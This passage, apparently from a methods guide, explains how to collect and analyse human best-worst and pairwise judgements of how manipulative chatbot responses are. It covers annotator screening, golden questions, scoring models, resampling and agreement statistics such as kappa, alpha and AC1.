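The alternative is a *golden question*, a normal-looking comparison whose answer researchers already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies bonuses for annotators who do well on such questions. Its theory implies that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the other questions. Otherwise, a careful annotator can fail because the answer is debatable, or a careless one can pass because the question stands out. In the paper's experiments with human preference data, golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than instructed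 manipulation checks did.

The paper also suggests that a handful of checks are too few to base a bonus on. In an ordinary statistical test, the error falls exponentially as researchers check more answers. But annotators who want a bonus can adjust their effort to the test, and for this case the paper derives a much slower rate, proportional to 1/√(n log n) for n checked answers. Checking 40 answers instead of 10 makes that quantity only about 2.5 times smaller.

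Calculating the chance of passing helps in choosing a pass mark. With five golden pairs and a pass mark of four, 19% of people who guess will pass. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, only about 5% will, and someone who gets 95% of pairs right will pass 99% of the time.

Best-worst sets need fewer checks, because a person who guesses has only a one-in-six chance of picking both the most and the least manipulative of three responses. If the pass mark is three out of four golden sets, fewer than 2% of guessers pass. These sets are harder to write, though, because both the most and the least manipulative responses have to be obvious.

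Failed attention checks don't always explain disappointing results. For *PATS*, Rooein and colleagues hired 120 teachers on Prolific and included a few pairs in which one conversation was clearly better, as attention checks. Only 42% of the teachers passed, and agreement among the teachers had a kappa below 0.2. The researchers doubted the results and ran a smaller study with four expert teachers recruited through professional channels.

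Besides inattention, the wording of the task was probably a problem. The question was which conversation provided "a better learning experience overall", but the instructions were to choose the one in which the tutor adapted better to the student's personality. A careful teacher could easily choose a different conversation under each criterion. In the follow-up study, experts answered separate questions about five qualities, including empathy and suitability to the student's personality, so they had clearer questions as well as more expertise.

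### Screening out disagreement

Checks can also remove people who read carefully but disagree with the researchers. Suppose 60% of annotators consider "You deserve better than this" manipulative and 40% consider it supportive. Two annotators chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If a qualification test counts "manipulative" as the correct answer in such cases and removes three-quarters of the people who disagree, agreement among the remaining annotators rises to 76% and the share who call the phrase manipulative rises to 86%, even though nobody is reading more carefully.

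Removing annotators who miss golden questions may be justified under prescriptive instructions, but a descriptive study should only use golden questions on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, such a question could pair a response that threatens the user with one that gives the same advice politely.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing annotators with an expert is a poor way to monitor preference data, because people have different preferences. They propose measuring how consistent each annotator's own answers are. Researchers who repeat questions with the responses in reverse order, to test for position effects, can also use the repeats to check consistency, although an annotator who always picks the longer response will still pass.

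Annotators can still disagree a lot after good screening. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, asked annotators whether a news interviewer had paraphrased a guest. Annotators first went through about 15 minutes of interactive training, with two comprehension checks and two attention checks. Of those who finished it, 49% passed. Even so, agreement on the three sets of interview excerpts was low, with an alpha between 0.19 and 0.32.

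Wegmann and colleagues then looked at 100 individual answers and judged 90% at least plausible. For instance, when a guest says that maybe the money will help and the host replies that it can't hurt, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a paraphrase. The 90% may be generous, since the researchers were judging answers to their own task, but it suggests that stricter screening would have removed many reasonable answers.

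Researchers should set the exclusion rules before collecting data, report how many annotators they removed, and show the main result with and without those annotators. If the winner changes, readers should know that the result depends on the screening.

### Annotators who use language models

An annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers summarising abstracts had used a language model for the task. The share could be lower for comparisons, since clicking a button takes less effort than writing a summary. But models have improved a lot since 2023, and a click leaves no text that could reveal whether a model made the choice.

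Annotators who get their answers from a chatbot are a particular problem when researchers use human judgements to check an LLM judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people 70% of the time and with the chatbot 90% of the time. If 30% of the supposedly human answers come from the chatbot, the measured agreement rises to 76%, because researchers are partly comparing the judge with another model.

The usual checks don't help much in catching annotators who use chatbots. A capable chatbot gets easy golden questions right and may well give the same answer when a question is repeated, so these annotators can look unusually reliable. A hidden instruction might catch some of them, but a chatbot could follow it too.

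Researchers can at least tell annotators not to use chatbots and explain why their own judgement matters. They can also disable copying on the page, although annotators can get around that with a screenshot. For a small set of judgements that will serve as the standard for an LLM judge, it may be worth having some people do the task on a video call and comparing their answers with those of the other annotators.

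Prolific lists failed authenticity checks, failed attention checks and exceptionally fast completion as possible reasons to refuse payment, each with specific conditions. Researchers should be cautious about refusing payment for these reasons, because an annotator who is wrongly accused loses their wages. If the evidence is doubtful, researchers can pay the annotator and leave the answers out of the analysis.

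## Turning best and worst choices into a ranking

For each question, the researchers know who answered it, which responses that person saw, and which ones the person picked as most and least manipulative. To find out which model manipulates most, the researchers have to combine these choices into one ranking. In best-worst scaling, "best" means having the most of the quality being measured, so the "best" response in a study of manipulation is the most manipulative one.

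### What one choice settles

In a set of k responses, the best one beats the other k − 1, and the worst one loses to the other k − 1. Both counts include the pair made up of the best and the worst, so a best-worst choice settles 2(k − 1) − 1 = 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

| Responses in the set | Pairs | Settled | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
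| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose an annotator sees A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most manipulative and D as the least. Her choices have these consequences:

- A beats B and A beats C, because she picked A as the most manipulative.
- B beats D and C beats D, because she picked D as the least manipulative.
- A beats D, for both reasons.
- The order of B and C stays unknown.

An open pair is different from a tie. The annotator might think B is far more manipulative than C, but the form didn't collect that comparison. If researchers code B and C as tied, they add a judgment of equality that she never made.

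Sometimes an annotator picks the same response as both best and worst, which the form should prevent. In laboratory experiments in *When is best-worst best?* (Hollis and Westbury, 2018), people judged properties of words, such as pleasantness, and the program told anyone who chose the same word for both answers to pick two different ones. If a form has already accepted such answers, researchers should drop both choices for that question, because they can't tell which one was the mistake. Otherwise, the two choices cancel out, and the response looks as if the annotator had placed it in the middle.

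### Combining annotators

Three people judge the same set of three responses. Their choices imply these rankings, from most to least manipulative:

| Annotator | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

One way to combine them is to take the majority for each pair. A beats B by 2 to 1, A beats C by 3 to 0, and B beats C by 2 to 1, so the order is A, B, C.

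The other common way is the *count score*:

count score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A was best twice and never worst, so its score is 2/3. B was best once and worst once, which gives 0, and C was worst twice, which gives −2/3. The order is again A, B, C.

Count scores and implied pairs are closely related. A best choice gives a response k − 1 wins, a worst choice gives it k − 1 losses, and a response in between gets one win and one loss, which cancel out. In sets of three, A's score of 2/3 therefore means it won five of its six implied pairs.

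Majorities and count scores can produce different rankings. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from most to least manipulative, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A comes first by majority because it beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But B has the higher count score, 0.4 to A's 0.2, because two annotators chose A as the least manipulative and nobody chose B. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the researchers want to know which response most annotators find more manipulative than each of the others, or which one annotators tend to rank high and rarely rank last.

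Majorities can contradict each other. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. No order fits all three results. Each response was best once and worst once, so every count score is zero.

Three people who guess will produce such a cycle in about 5.6% of sets (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings), so a few cycles in a study of 100 questions are not a concern. A cycle on a single question suggests that these annotators did not agree on an order.

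A count score of zero can mean that everyone placed a response in the middle, or that half of the annotators found it the most manipulative and half found it the least. This difference matters, particularly in a descriptive study, so it helps to report the shares of best and worst choices alongside the score.

### Designing overlapping sets

If a study compares three models, all three responses to a question fit into one set. With seven models, or 500 responses to place on one scale, no annotator can see everything at once, so researchers make many smaller, overlapping sets that compare each item with a range of others.

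Researchers usually use about 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, so each item appears in six to eight sets. With sets of three, 2 sets per item give only six appearances. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used 2 sets of four per item to measure how angry, afraid, joyful or sad the writers of 7,097 tweets were. They generated the sets at random, but made sure that each tweet appeared in eight sets and that no two tweets appeared together more than once. Each tweet was therefore compared with 24 others, and three annotators judged each set.

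The split-half reliability of their scores ranged from 0.78 for anger to 0.88 for joy. Abdalla and colleagues reached 0.84 with 5,500 pairs of sentences, 11,000 sets and only two annotators per set. Both studies used short texts, so these numbers are a starting point for planning a study of chatbot answers, which may not reach the same reliability.

Few pairs of items appear in the same set in such a design. The 1,701 anger tweets form about 1.4 million pairs, and only about 1.4% of them appeared together. The rest of the order depends on indirect comparisons. If X beats Y in one set and Y beats Z in another, X probably beats Z too.

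Hollis and Westbury followed similar rules but also never showed two participants the same set. This compares items with more rivals, but makes it impossible to check whether two people agree on a set. Measuring agreement requires showing at least some sets to several annotators.

For a small number of models, researchers can use a *balanced incomplete block design*, in which every item appears equally often and every pair meets equally often. Seven models fit into seven sets of three:

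ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC

Each model appears in three sets, and each of the 21 pairs of models appears together in exactly one set. With 70 user questions, the team can randomly assign ten to each set, so that every pair appears together on ten questions. All the responses in a set should answer the same question, because otherwise annotators may compare topics instead of answers.

### When count scores mislead

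A count score depends on an item's rivals as well as on the item. Here is an invented example with six responses in three sets:

| Set | Most manipulative | Least manipulative | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | C | A, B, C |
| C, D, E | C | E | C, D, E |
| D, E, F | D | F | D, E, F |

The implied rankings fit together without any contradiction, and the only order that agrees with all of them is A, B, C, D, E, F. The count scores give a different order:

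| Response | Times shown | Best | Worst | Count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

D scores higher than C, although C beat D the only time they were compared. C lost points because one of its two sets contained the two most manipulative responses, while D was in a set with the two least manipulative ones.

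Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez explain that, ideally, the strongest rival an item meets would be weak in some sets and strong in others, because then the share of sets in which the item comes first reflects its intensity. Nobody knows the intensities in advance, so they drew the sets at random. Random sets only partly achieve the ideal, because with 24 random rivals, the average strength of an item's rivals still varies from item to item, with a standard deviation about a fifth of that of the items' own strengths.

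Scores can also be coarse. If each item appears in eight sets and one annotator judges each set, the count score can take only 17 values, in steps of 1/8, so a study of 1,000 responses will have many ties. In *Adding volition to word processing*, people chose the most and least useful of six words, and each word appeared six times in each of three batches. Scores from two batches correlated at only 0.57, while all 18 appearances together gave an estimated reliability of 0.80.

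How much the scoring method matters depends on the design. Hollis and Westbury applied five methods to their balanced sets and found the differences so small that any of them would have done. But Hollis (2018), in *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs*, reports that newer scoring methods consistently beat older ones for large collections. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* warns that counting votes is difficult when some items are never compared with each other or when observers judge different items, and recommends fitting a scale. So counting is fine if every model is compared with every other equally often. A team that adds a new model halfway through and compares it only with the strongest rivals needs to fit a statistical model.

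### Three models of the choice

A statistical model assigns each item a *utility*, a number u for how much of the construct the item has, and uses a formula to turn utilities into probabilities of being chosen. Researchers fit the model by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between utilities affect these probabilities, so researchers usually set the average utility to zero.

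For pairs, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model from the test for position effects. Without the order term, and with each strength π written as e<sup>u</sup>, the probability that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = e<sup>u<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>u<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>u<sub>j</sub></sup>)

Reward models use the same curve. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. A win over a strong rival raises an item's estimated utility more than a win over a weak one, so the estimates account for some items having faced stronger rivals than others.

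The *maxdiff model* describes the best and worst choices together. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, define it in a form that is equivalent to this:

P(best i, worst j) = e<sup>u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>u<sub>r</sub> − u<sub>s</sub></sup> over all possible choices of best r and worst s)

It is as if the annotator looked at every possible combination of best and worst and favoured those with the largest difference.

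The *sequential model* assumes that she picks the best response from the whole set and then the worst from the rest:

P(best i, worst j) = [ e<sup>u<sub>i</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>u<sub>r</sub></sup> over the whole set) ] × [ e<sup>−u<sub>j</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>−u<sub>s</sub></sup> over the set without i) ]

With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the two models give these probabilities:

| Most | Least | Implied ranking | Maxdiff | Sequential |
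|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | ABC | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| A | B | ACB | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B | C | BAC | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| B | A | BCA | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | B | CAB | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| C | A | CBA | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The most likely choice is A as best and C as worst. Under maxdiff, its probability is e² = 7.39 divided by the sum for all six choices, 13.70, which gives 0.54. Under the sequential model, A is chosen as best with probability 0.67, and C is then chosen as the worse of the remaining two with probability 0.73, which gives 0.49.

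The maxdiff formula also shows how much rivals affect a count score. A response with a utility of 0 has an expected count score of 0.58 if both of its rivals have a utility of −1, but −0.58 if both have a utility of 1.

*Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) points out that most software packages call the sequential model "MaxDiff". Because the names can be confusing, a report should give the model's formula. It also shouldn't mix utilities from different models, because they are on different scales. If people choose as the maxdiff model describes, A beats B in 76% of implied pairs, while Bradley-Terry gives 73% for the same utilities.

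The order of the two steps also matters. If annotators pick the worst response first, the probabilities of ACB and BAC in the sequential column swap, to 0.22 and 0.18. The sequential model relies on Luce's axiom, which holds that the relative chances of two options being chosen as best don't depend on what else is in the set. De Palma and Kilani prove that if people choose from an underlying ranking, their best and worst choices can both satisfy the axiom only if all the options are equally likely to be chosen, which makes the asymmetry hard to avoid.

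Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015), in *Basic models*, report that the models give fairly similar estimates for whole groups, though the differences matter more when researchers model each person separately. They advise matching the model to the way people made their choices. If the form asks for the most manipulative response before it shows the question about the least manipulative one, the sequential model is the natural choice.

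For sets of three, the sequential model is identical to the *Plackett-Luce model*, a standard model for full rankings in which people pick the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes an R package that can fit it. A common problem in small studies is that one model wins every comparison, so no finite utility fits the data best. The same happens in the example with six responses, where no choice contradicted the order. The package keeps every estimate finite by adding a few imaginary comparisons with an invented item, which also pulls the utilities slightly towards each other.

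### Whether best and worst choices are equally reliable

These models assume that annotators are equally good at picking the best and the worst response. *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* (2014) tested this with a national survey about hair care. People apparently chose in two steps and were more likely to start with the worst option. Their second choices were more predictable than their first. Apart from this order effect, worst choices were more predictable than best choices, which the paper interprets as people being surer of what they like least than of what they like most.

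If annotators choose the worst output more consistently than the best, a model can account for this by multiplying the utilities by a larger number for worst choices. Suppose outputs A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −1. With a multiplier of 1, an annotator picks C as the worst with probability 0.67. With a multiplier of 1.5, the probability rises to 0.79.

This may not apply to judgements of text. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) calculated separate kappas for the two choices. Their texts came from an 1845 survey in which Bavarian foresters described how common various animals were. Seven postgraduates each judged 50 sets of four texts and picked the ones that described the most and least common animals.

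| Who was compared | Best | Worst | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (average of five pairs) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4 (average of seven) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 (average of seven) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Two language models (average of three pairs) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Haider and colleagues say the worst text seemed easier to identify, probably because of an artifact of their data. Among people, agreement on the worst text and agreement on the best differ by only 0.01. Three of the five pairs agreed more on the worst text, and two agreed more on the best. With 50 sets, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so even the larger differences between individual pairs could be due to chance. Lower values for both choices together are expected, because two people then have two opportunities to disagree.

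When raters pick the most and least manipulative responses, which choice is more reliable probably depends on the responses. If one of three responses threatens the user and the other two are harmless, nearly all raters will agree on the most manipulative, but their choice of the least manipulative will be close to a guess. The position of the responses can add to this difference in reliability, since it can affect the two choices differently.

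Implied pairs don't all depend on the same choice. When an annotator ranks three responses ABC by choosing A as best and C as worst, "A beats B" follows from her best choice alone and "B beats C" from her worst choice alone. If agreement on the worst choice is close to chance, the order of B and C means very little. Researchers can compare the two choices by ranking the models twice, once by how often annotators chose them as most manipulative and once by how rarely they chose them as least manipulative. If the two rankings differ a lot, a single score would hide the difference.

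### Why implied pairs aren't independent evidence

The pairs implied by one best-and-worst choice all depend on one person's reading of the set, as do the pairs from one of InstructGPT's rankings. If that person misreads A in a set of three, both comparisons involving A may be wrong. Software for pairwise comparisons usually treats every pair as a separate observation, so it calculates confidence intervals that are too narrow.

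Here is an invented study with 60 user questions. Five annotators make a best-worst choice among three models' responses to each question, which gives 300 choices and 900 implied pairs. Model A is in 600 of those pairs. The three models are in fact about equally manipulative, so A should win about half of its pairs. How uncertain its share of wins appears depends on what the researchers treat as independent:

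| What counts as independent | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Each of the 600 implied pairs | ± 4.0 points |
| Each of the 300 choices | ± 4.6 points |
| Each of the 60 questions | ± 7.4 points |

The margin grows in the second row because a response that beats B is also likely to beat C. For three equally matched responses, the correlation between beating B and beating C is 1/3.

The much larger increase in the last row comes from agreement between annotators. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.4 between the scores two people give A's response to the same question. With five people per question, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4 = 2.6. If A wins 56% of its pairs, it looks more manipulative than the average of its rivals under the first margin, but under the last, chance could easily explain the result.

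### How splitting rankings can bias the estimates

*Rank breaking* means splitting a ranking into pairs and then analyzing them with a method that assumes the pairs are independent. It makes intervals too narrow and can also produce *inconsistent* estimates, which stay wrong however much data researchers collect. Whether the estimates are inconsistent depends on which pairs they keep.

In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues study full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model. They prove that using all the pairs in each ranking gives consistent estimates, while using only neighbouring pairs does so only if all the items are equal.

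Counting only neighbouring pairs in each ranking can distort the win rates, even though in the ranking ABC "A beats C" seems to add nothing to "A beats B" and "B beats C". In the sequential column above, A truly beats C 88% of the time. If researchers count only the rankings in which A and C are next to each other, they leave out ABC, the most common one, and A's share falls to 81%.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated rankings. Using all pairs was about as accurate as the standard method for fitting the full model and took much less time. Both did better than using only neighbours. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the standard method did best, but the test favoured it because its own result on all 5,000 rankings was used as the "true" answer.

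With sets of three, a best-worst choice gives the full ranking, so researchers can use all three implied pairs without biasing the utilities, as long as the Plackett-Luce model is about right. With sets of four, the choice leaves one pair unordered. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairs are safe to use from such partial rankings. An item's wins are safe only if the ranking places every other item either above or below it, with at least one below. When A is best, D is worst and B and C are in between, only A meets this condition. The pairs A–B, A–C and A–D are therefore safe, while B–D and C–D introduce a bias.

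The bias arises because an annotator tends to see the two responses chosen as neither best nor worst as closely matched. Leaving out these close results makes the gaps look bigger than they are.

Suppose four responses, A to D, follow the Plackett-Luce model, and each beats the next one 66.7% of the time. If annotators report only the best and the worst, B wins 68.8% of its implied pairs against C instead of 66.7%, and A wins 90.5% against D instead of 88.9%. The order is still right, and most studies would not detect the difference. The bias could matter more if a team uses the exact size of a gap, for example to decide whether a new model meets a fixed limit.

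There is little reason to accept even a small bias, though. Khetan and Oh developed their method for long partial rankings, where fitting the full model can take too much computing time. A set of four has only 12 possible best-worst choices, so a computer can fit the maxdiff or sequential model without splitting the choices into pairs.

### Resampling questions and annotators

Fitting the right model corrects the utilities, but the intervals will still be too narrow if the software treats every choice as independent. Using fewer pairs may help. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits each ranking into pairs that share no items, which makes the pairs from one ranking independent under the Plackett-Luce model. But a set of three items then gives one pair instead of three, and the method doesn't account for dependence between the choices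 of several people judging the same question.

A better remedy is to *resample*, which means drawing new datasets from the collected one and seeing how much the result changes. The important thing is to draw whole questions and whole annotators, and never single pairs:

1. Draw user questions at random from the study, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some questions will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
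2. Draw annotators in the same way.
3. Give each best-worst choice a weight equal to the number of times its question was drawn multiplied by the number of times its annotator was drawn.
4. Calculate the count scores or fit the model again with these weights.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Resampling whole questions keeps all the choices about a question together, so five people who agree about one question no longer count as five separate pieces of evidence. Resampling whole annotators likewise keeps someone with unusual views who answered 100 questions from counting as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Researchers can also report how often each model came first across the resamples, which is often easier to understand than an interval around a utility.

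A team that wants to know how the models compare on user questions in general has to resample the questions. If the study covers a fixed list, such as 40 questions that a company's policy requires every model to pass, the team can keep the same questions and resample only the annotators.

Resampling only three or four annotators gives unreliable intervals, because so few people can't show how much annotators in general differ. The team can still resample the questions, and it should show each annotator's ranking separately. If all of them put the same model first, the result doesn't depend on one person, but readers still can't tell what a larger group would have chosen.

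## Measuring agreement and reading a low value

Two studies can rank the same models in the same order even if annotators agreed on nearly every question in one and on little more than half in the other. Researchers therefore report a measure of agreement next to the ranking. The common measures can give very different values for the same answers.

### The main measures

Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. If three annotators pick A, A and B, it is 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who guess agree 50% of the time when they choose between two responses, and 17% of the time when they rank three.

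Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is for two annotators. Suppose one picks the new model's response on a share p<sub>1</sub> of questions and the other on a share p<sub>2</sub>. If they answered independently, they would agree this often:

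chance agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

If one annotator prefers output A over output B 60% of the time and the other does so 70% of the time, chance agreement is 54%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.46.

*Fleiss' kappa* works for larger groups because it uses the share of each answer across all annotators. Different people can judge different questions, but the same number of people must judge each question.

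*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For plain choices between two responses, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa. But alpha also works when some questions have more answers than others, as long as each has at least two, so it is the usual choice when annotators skip questions or see only some of them.

Alpha also has an *ordinal* form that gives more weight to larger disagreements, so a disagreement between first and third place counts for more than one between first and second. Suppose two annotators rank three responses and always disagree about the order of the last two, as in ABC and ACB. They give the same place to one response in three, as they would by guessing, so plain alpha is about 0. It is also about 0 if one annotator's ranking is always the reverse of the other's, as in ABC and CBA.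 Ordinal alpha is about 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second.

| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Pairs, with the same two annotators throughout | Cohen's kappa |
| Pairs, with an equal number of answers per question | Fleiss' kappa |
| Full rankings, or best-worst sets of three | Ordinal alpha |
| Best-worst sets of four or more | A separate kappa for the best and the worst choice |
| Questions with unequal numbers of answers | Alpha |

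### Lopsided answers

Chance correction can give surprising results when most answers favour one side. Suppose two annotators each pick the new model's response 90% of the time. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A breakdown of the answers explains the low value:

| | Annotator 2 picks new | Annotator 2 picks old |
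|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks new | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Annotator 1 picks old | 7.5% | 2.5% |

When one annotator picks the old model, the other picks it only a quarter of the time. They agree that the new model is usually better, but mostly disagree about which questions the old model answers better.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different coefficient, *AC1*, to avoid this problem. It uses the same overall formula but another value for chance agreement. With K possible answers, where π is the share of each answer:

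chance agreement = (sum of π(1 − π) over all answers) / (K − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.67/0.82, or about 0.82. A version of Gwet's coefficient also handles ordinal data and missing answers, according to *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*.

Supporters of AC1 argue that it fits raw agreement better. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. Kappa was 0.565 for one pair and 0.600 for another, while AC1 was 0.757 and 0.840 for the same pairs. Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, whereas kappa's estimate of it can get close to 100%.

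Critics object to that limit. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that it applies even if some raters answer completely at random. Suppose two annotators read nothing and each tick "not manipulative" at random 90% of the time. They would agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78, high enough to hide that neither had read anything.

The better choice depends on whether annotators could produce the lopsided answers without reading. On a yes-or-no question, they could do so by ticking "no" nearly every time, so kappa's correction is reasonable. Researchers should publish the breakdown of answers alongside kappa.

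In a pairwise comparison with random order, an annotator who doesn't read the responses can't favour the new model, because they don't know which response it wrote. Researchers can therefore code the answers as A and B instead of "new" and "old", assigning the labels at random for each question but keeping them the same for all its annotators. Each label then gets about half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa and AC1 are both 0.70 in the example. A study should report how it coded the answers, since the same data can give a kappa of 0.17 or 0.70.

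*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. The comparison on personality disorders, however, uses those labels for both.

### Agreement with ties

An older way to handle ties is *tie-discounted agreement*. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, gave a pair of annotators one point if they agreed, half a point if only one of them declared a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite sides. Their annotators, researchers and students, scored 0.72 on about 120 comparisons that two people judged. On the simpler question of whether a response was acceptable, they agreed 84% of the time.

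The 0.72 is not corrected for chance. If annotators declare ties at random on a share t of questions and split their other answers evenly, their expected score is (1 + t²)/2. With 20% ties, that is 0.52, and the corrected score is about 0.42. With 95% ties, annotators who guess would score 0.95. For new studies, ordinal alpha is a better choice, with a tie as the category between the two sides.

### Typical values in preference studies

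Agreement on preferences is usually modest. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) calculated alpha for 20 datasets and got 0.28 for MultiPref, the collection of preferences between model responses. Most of the other datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, including one on images (0.12) and one on videos (0.04).

Two other recent studies show how much agreement values vary. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people picked the more persuasive of two arguments. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people per question compared responses in dementia-care dialogues. By contrast, reviewers in *BLUEX v2* (2026) checked exam answers against a rubric.

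| Study | Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive argument | 56.0% | Alpha 0.12 |
| Omar and colleagues | Preferred response (MultiPref) | Not reported | Alpha 0.28 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Better response in dementia care | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, ordinal alpha 0.59 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 94.5% | Cohen's kappa 0.82 |

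Verbal labels for these values are not very informative. Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *SocialPersona* (2026) follows a stricter convention, under which values below 0.67 are "tentative". Its annotators reached an alpha of 0.65 when judging how well dialogue responses covered a user's interests, which is "tentative" under that convention but would be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

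Pooling scores for different qualities can also make agreement look higher. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and notes that this exceeds the average for the separate qualities because differences between the qualities add to the pooled figure. If all raters give high scores for fluency and low scores for depth, they will seem to agree even if they disagree about which responses are deeper.

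Agreement can also be low for constructs that aren't morally loaded. Li and colleagues had three freelancers rank three explanations of a scientific topic in each of 104 tasks, and report an overall agreement of only 0.167. Two of the annotators had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, which means they put 71% of pairs of explanations in the same order. It isn't clear which coefficient the 0.167 is. If it is the average tau of the three pairs of annotators, the other two pairs averaged about 0.04, so the third annotator may have ranked by quite different criteria.

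A low value can also occur by chance when the sample is small. Klie and colleagues surveyed papers that introduce text datasets and found that many calculated agreement on too few items and did not interpret the result. If two annotators agree on 70% of 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

### Finding the source of disagreement

A low agreement value can come from carelessness, unclear instructions, nearly identical responses, or real differences of view, and each cause has a different check.

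Asking annotators the same question twice measures how often they contradict themselves. Suppose they give the same answer 82% of the time. This would happen if each annotator had a settled preference on every question but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time. If different annotators also agreed with each other 82% of the time, these slips would explain all the disagreement. If they agreed only 60% of the time, two annotators would have to hold opposite preferences on about a third of questions.

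People may contradict themselves because they are careless or because the choice is close, so it is useful to repeat some easy questions too. The drug discovery study repeated five questions, which is enough to learn something about a whole group but not much about one person, because nearly one in five people who guess between two options would get at least four matches, as with five golden questions.

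A team can test whether the instructions are lowering agreement by revising them and running a second pilot, with a new group of annotators split randomly between the old and new versions. If agreement is higher with the new version, the old wording was part of the problem, although a narrower definition can also raise agreement. Small pilots will detect only large improvements. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes nearly 300 questions per version, if each version has its own questions and two annotators judge each question.

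If agreement is low because the responses are nearly identical, it should rise as the difference between them grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators agree 50% of the time when the responses have equal utilities, 61% when the utilities differ by 1 and 79% when they differ by 2. *STATe-of-Thoughts* checked this by sorting pairs of arguments into small, medium and large gaps. Human agreement was 58.4%, 51.5% and 58.3%, with no sign of the expected rise. But the gaps came from an LLM judge's comparisons, and may have been large for pairs that people found similar. A better test estimates the gaps from one group of annotators and measures agreement in another.

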